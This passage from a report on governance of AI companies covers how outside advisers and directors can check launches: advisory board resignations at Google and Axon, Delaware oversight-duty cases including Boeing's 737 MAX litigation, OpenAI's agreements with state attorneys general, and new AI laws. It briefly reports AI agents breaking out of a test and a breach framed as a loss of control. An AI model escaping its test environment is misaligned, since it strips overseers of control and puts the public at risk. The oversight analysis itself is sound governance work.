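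Google's council was ended before it had met, so it had no effect on any product, and ending it didn't visibly change one either. Acquisti's departure embarrassed Google, but the staff petition probably did more to end the council. As at OpenAI in 2023, employees had more power over an outside body than its members had over the company.

The resignations at Axon had a clearer effect. The board had spent more than a year studying whether police should test drones armed with Tasers, and a majority had advised against even a limited trial. In the following weeks a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June 2022 Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Within days nine members had decided to resign, and on 5 June the chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company was pausing the project.

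The nine published their reasons the next day. Their vote had not kept Axon from going ahead, but their resignations, together with public criticism, led Smith to pause the project within four days, though not to abandon it. The company also lost a board whose advice it had followed in 2019, when it kept face recognition off its body cameras. The remaining members and Axon's new advisers had less reason to expect that the company would listen.

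Axon's nine members left together over one decision that any newspaper reader could understand, and because the company had announced the plan itself, they didn't need to reveal any secrets. By contrast, a member of an AI company's committee would often be leaving over test results that she had promised to keep confidential. If she can say only that she disagreed, executives can claim that she left because she was too busy or had fallen out with a colleague.

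Anthropic is now listed, so American securities rules apply when one of its directors resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices. The company must disclose the disagreement within four business days and publish any letter she wrote about it. The rule doesn't cover trustees, who aren't directors, and it doesn't yet cover OpenAI, whose shares don't trade publicly. Both companies could give every outside member the same right in their own rules.

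A resignation also changes the next vote. If one of the trust's three directors had left Anthropic's board in protest in early October, the other two would have been outnumbered by the three directors the trust hadn't elected, and the executives would no longer have needed a tie-break. At OpenAI, a Foundation director who resigns lets the directors she disagreed with choose her successor. A director who wants to use her resignation to delay a launch does better to announce before the vote that she will resign if it passes, and to keep her seat until then.

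## Legal duties and outside enforcement

A director who votes against a launch may be protecting herself from lawsuits as well as protecting the public. Stockholders can sue directors who made no attempt to guard against a disaster that cost the company money. Attorneys general and regulators can also act, partly under AI rules that governments have written since 2025. Outside enforcement can help a safety committee only if someone has both the legal right and a reason to pursue it.

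### The duty to oversee

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines their directors' legal duties. One is a duty of oversight, which comes from a case about Caremark International, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million in the 1990s after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. In 1996 William Allen, who headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, because he thought the claim was weak. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that a reporting system gives them the information they need.

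The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that had paid $50 million because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court treated a breach as disloyalty rather than carelessness. Most companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but Delaware law doesn't let charters excuse disloyalty.

To prove a breach, a stockholder must show either that the directors completely failed to set up any reporting system, or that they set one up and then consciously ignored it or its warnings. Either way, she must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job.

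She also has to win the right to sue, because the claim belongs to the company and the board normally decides whether to pursue it. To take that decision away from the board, she must set out specific facts showing that a majority of the directors can't judge the claim impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. A board with an independent majority therefore usually keeps control of any claim against its chief executive.

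The best-known case in which stockholders got past this stage involved Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker. According to *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the company had ten positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2014. Managers knew, but that year's board minutes don't mention it. The company recalled some products in February 2015. The directors first discussed the problem two days later and left the response to management. Three people died in the outbreak.

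The lower court had dismissed the claim against the directors because Blue Bell had safety manuals and outside audits, and government inspectors visited its plants. Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, wrote that management had made these arrangements. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule about what managers had to report. The state's Supreme Court let the case continue, and the two sides settled for $60 million in 2020. Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards* warned at the time that directors of private companies should take notice. Those directors now include OpenAI Group's.

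Most of these claims fail. Strine explains that plaintiffs usually have to concede that the board had some system, such as a relevant committee, regular reports or outside auditors. A suit over deaths from General Motors cars failed because GM's board received reports on risk, and the stockholders were arguing only that it should have had a better system. Courts leave the design to directors because no board can know everything that happens in a large company.

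The oversight duty also doesn't require any particular decision. If directors read an accurate report that a legal launch carries a 5% risk of serious harm, discuss it and approve the launch, they have probably met the duty. A safety committee can use the duty to demand such a report but not to force a delay.

### Boeing's board before and after the crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. Two public pension funds led a suit against the directors. Zurn (2021) had to take their allegations as true at that stage of *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

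According to those allegations, none of the Boeing board's five committees was responsible for the safety of the company's planes. When the directors approved the MAX in August 2011, they asked about engines, schedules and customer contracts. Three people who were present said nobody asked whether putting larger engines on an existing design was safe. Employees could take safety concerns to an internal review board, but it consisted of middle managers and had no link to the directors.

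After the first crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, waited a week before writing to the directors, then told them the MAX fleet was safe. The directors' first call about the crash, on 23 November, was optional. Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had both judged the risk of another crash unacceptable unless Boeing changed the software. The FAA expected a fatal crash every two to three years. Management didn't tell the board about these assessments. In late February 2019 the directors decided to put off any investigation, and the second plane crashed two weeks later.

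Judge Morgan Zurn ruled that the stockholders could proceed with both claims, that the board had no system for overseeing airplane safety and that it had ignored the first crash as a warning. She found some of the evidence of bad faith in the directors' own words. Five days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins had sent an email proposing that the board spend a whole meeting on quality and safety. At Medtronic, a medical device company, he had begun every board meeting with those subjects. Zurn took his email as a sign that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

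Collins's email helped the plaintiffs because the board hadn't acted sooner. An outside member who writes down a concern early similarly prevents her colleagues from claiming later that nobody raised it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises directors to document their safety oversight, since stockholders can demand to see the records. Delaware narrowed that right in 2025. Stockholders can still generally get minutes and the papers a board received, but directors' emails are now harder to get. A committee member who wants a warning to carry legal weight should therefore have it entered in the minutes.

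The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid in full, and the directors denied wrongdoing. Boeing put the economic harm from grounding the MAX at more than $20 billion, so the company recovered about 1% of its loss. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022), the pension funds' lawyer said it would have been very difficult to prove the directors liable for failures before the first crash, but he thought the claim about the months between the crashes was stronger. One stockholder objected that the directors should pay something themselves and that a pilot should join the board, but Zurn approved the settlement without either.

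Directors who are sued rarely pay from their own pockets. The law professors Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner reported in 2006 that they had found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies did so. Insurance is useful because few people would join a safety committee if one mistake could cost them their house, but it also means that a lawsuit threatens directors mainly with embarrassment and years of questioning by lawyers.

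### What Boeing's safety committee changed and missed

The settlement built on changes Boeing had already made. In April 2019 its board set up a temporary committee on airplane safety, though a retired admiral was the only director present at more than half of its 18 fact-finding sessions. In August, on that committee's recommendation, the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. By October, executives and the board were receiving safety reports, and the directors had a way to receive employees' complaints for the first time.

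Under the settlement, only independent directors could sit on the committee. The chief aerospace safety officer had to report to it regularly, including on employees' complaints, and to the full board at least twice a year. At least three directors needed experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. Lieff Cabraser, one of the funds' law firms, writes in *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation* that Boeing also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson whom employees could approach with safety concerns.

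On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. All 177 people on board survived. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel four months earlier so that others could repair rivets, and closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal, so no inspector checked the work.

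The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had repeated problems with how its workers recorded the removal of parts. It blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and the FAA for failing to make the company fix the problem. A committee of directors couldn't have noticed four missing bolts, but it might have noticed the repeated problems if it had asked for a list of faults that audits had found more than once.

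The following month, a panel of experts that Congress had ordered the FAA to convene published its findings on Boeing's safety culture. The panel had read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and interviewed over 250 people. It found a disconnect between senior management and other employees on safety. Many employees didn't understand the company's new safety procedures or know which reporting system to use. Managers who decided on employees' pay and promotion could also investigate their complaints, so employees had reason to fear retaliation.

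Boeing's directors had gone from receiving almost no safety information to receiving regular reports, but those reports could include only what employees were willing to pass on. In the first two months of 2024, after the accident, employees filed several times as many safety reports as in the same months of 2023. Some of the increase must have come from new problems and Boeing's appeals to staff, but some employees had probably kept quiet before.

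The FAA, not the committee, imposed the clearest limit on Boeing. It capped production of the MAX at 38 planes a month in January 2024 and raised the cap to 42 only in October 2025. The settlement's rules on reporting and expertise were binding for at least four years, a period that ended in 2026, counting from the final judgment in March 2022. The ombudsperson has to stay for five years, but the settlement no longer obliges the board to keep the other rules.

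### What the duty means for AI companies

Losing control of a model is as central a risk to OpenAI or Anthropic as a crash is to Boeing. Zurn called airplane safety "essential and mission critical" to Boeing's business and noted that outside regulators governed it. US regulators don't approve AI models before release, so AI companies could argue that their boards have more freedom. That argument has weakened since California began requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. A director who ignores the framework may now be ignoring a legal obligation.

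Stockholders would still find it hard to sue over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI already had the Safety and Security Committee, with a route for reports, so stockholders couldn't easily argue that the company had no oversight system. If the May warnings never reached the directors, the case would resemble the one against GM, where a system existed but didn't work well enough. So a committee can protect a company's directors from liability even if it has no real power.

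The second ground for liability is more useful to outside members. Once directors know that agents have broken out of a test, a later breakout is much harder to excuse, and the minutes will record what the directors had heard. An outside member can remind the board of this warning and ask how it will respond. Even a weak remedy might protect the board in court, but it would take a real risk by doing nothing.

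A Delaware judge ruled in 2023, in a case about McDonald's, that senior officers owe a similar duty within their own areas and must report serious warning signs upwards. The rule would probably cover Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. An executive who is unsure whether to tell the board about an incident therefore has a personal reason to do so.

OpenAI Group's stockholders couldn't use the duty against Kolter and Christiano, who aren't directors of that company. The two are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, which has no stockholders. Anthropic's trustees aren't company directors either. Stockholders therefore have the most difficulty suing the people these arrangements most depend on, which leaves those people freer both to object and to do nothing.

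Stockholders also sue to recover the company's losses, not the public's. If an AI model helped someone make a weapon and nobody could trace it to the company, the company might have no loss to recover. Directors bound only by the oversight duty would still have too little reason to avoid harm to outsiders.

### California's and Delaware's agreements with OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware come closer to protecting the public. Both officials supervise charities in their states, so OpenAI needed them not to oppose its 2025 restructuring. In return, it made several promises, most of which appear in both agreements.

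| Promise | What it gives outside members | What was public by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group's directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions | An argument against commercial reasons for a launch | It is in the company's charter |
| The SSC can require safeguards, up to halting a release, and has a contractual approval right | Power | Two formal requests for delay; the contract is secret |
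| The SSC's chair can observe OpenAI Group's board meetings | Information | Nothing about how he uses this right |
| OpenAI Group gives the Foundation staff and resources free of charge | Help with analysis | No sign of staff for oversight |
| The company publishes a yearly report on its progress towards the mission | A public record to compare with what they hear | The first was due in late October |
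| Leaders of both organisations meet the attorneys general's offices regularly | A route to someone who can act | Nothing about the meetings |

Under the mission-only rule, OpenAI Group's directors must leave stockholders' interests, which they would otherwise have to balance, out of safety decisions. In the earlier example, directors who follow the rule should refuse a launch at close to the public's 1% threshold, not the company's 9%. A committee member could also object if a launch review included a slide on lost revenue.

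But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and executives can present almost any commercial aim as a means to it. They might say that revenue pays for safety research and that a delay lets a less careful competitor go first. These arguments may be sincere and even right. The rule limits the reasons directors may give, but it is less certain to change their decisions, because it would be very hard to prove in court that a director who spoke of the mission was thinking of the share price.

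The rule also leaves few people with both a reason and a right to enforce it. OpenAI Group's ordinary stockholders gain nothing from a rule that requires directors to ignore stockholders' profits. The Foundation can remove the company's directors, but most of the Foundation's own directors also sit on the company's board and would be removing themselves. If the company broke the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, the Foundation would presumably have to bring the claim, and the same directors would have to authorise it.

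The remaining outside enforcers are the attorneys general. California's can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, which could make up for some of the committee's lack of staff. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change in the company's mission, which would give the states time to go to court. The regular meetings could be the most useful provision for outside members, if Kolter attends any of them without executives.

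In September 2026 Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on both the mission-only rule and the promise of resources. It based the first rating on the Hugging Face breach and other incidents, but a breach caused by bad judgement doesn't prove that anyone put profit first. The group reported no enforcement by either state. It also asked OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would survive the company's reportedly planned public offering.

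California sued OpenAI in November, which is the strongest action an outside authority has taken over the breach. The complaint's title lists abatement, an injunction and civil penalties as remedies. California usually seeks those under its nuisance and business practices laws, so the suit doesn't look like a simple claim that OpenAI broke the agreements. A court order could still help the SSC more than the agreements have if it required OpenAI to report every loss of control to the committee.

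### Newer laws and the White House accord

The European Union, three American states and the White House have all produced rules or promises for developers of the most capable models.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets the most demanding standards for boards. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to make a board committee or an independent body responsible for overseeing severe risks. They also agree to provide enough staff, money, computing power and information to the people responsible, and not to retaliate against employees who take concerns to the authorities. The code is voluntary, but it is the main way to show compliance with the EU's legally binding AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue for breaking the Act's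 rules on these models.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is small for companies of this size. Directors get regular summaries of employees' anonymous reports, but the law doesn't require a board committee. Its protection against retaliation covers employees who work on serious risks, but not an outside director who loses her seat for objecting.

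New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Outside committee members gain little from it directly, but a company that must tell the state about an incident within three days will find it hard to justify telling its own safety committee later than that.

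Illinois's law adds independent audits. An auditor could tell a committee whether staff had followed the framework, which none of the evaluators working at OpenAI is checking. Outside members would benefit most if the auditor sent them the full report directly, as a company's financial auditor reports to its audit committee.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump described it as "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

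| Instrument | Information for outside members | Power over a launch | Protection | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, for the body that oversees risk | None | For employees | Voluntary, but the law behind it binds |
| California's SB 53 | Employees' reports, for directors | None | For employees who work on serious risks | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Little directly | None | None for members | From January 2027 |
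| Illinois's audit law | Audit findings, if the company shares them | None | None for members | Yes |
| White House accord | Possibly, through the auditor and committee | None known | None known | No |

None of the five gives outside members a vote on a launch. OpenAI's agreements do more on this point, but they apply only to OpenAI.

The accord's weakness in court may matter less than it seems, because the Delaware duty applies to any committee a company sets up. If an external auditor tells a board committee at OpenAI Group or Anthropic that staff are skipping required tests, the directors can't safely ignore the warning just because the company didn't have to create the committee or hire the auditor. Google's parent is also a Delaware corporation, but Meta's stockholders approved its move to Texas, where directors may face a different standard.
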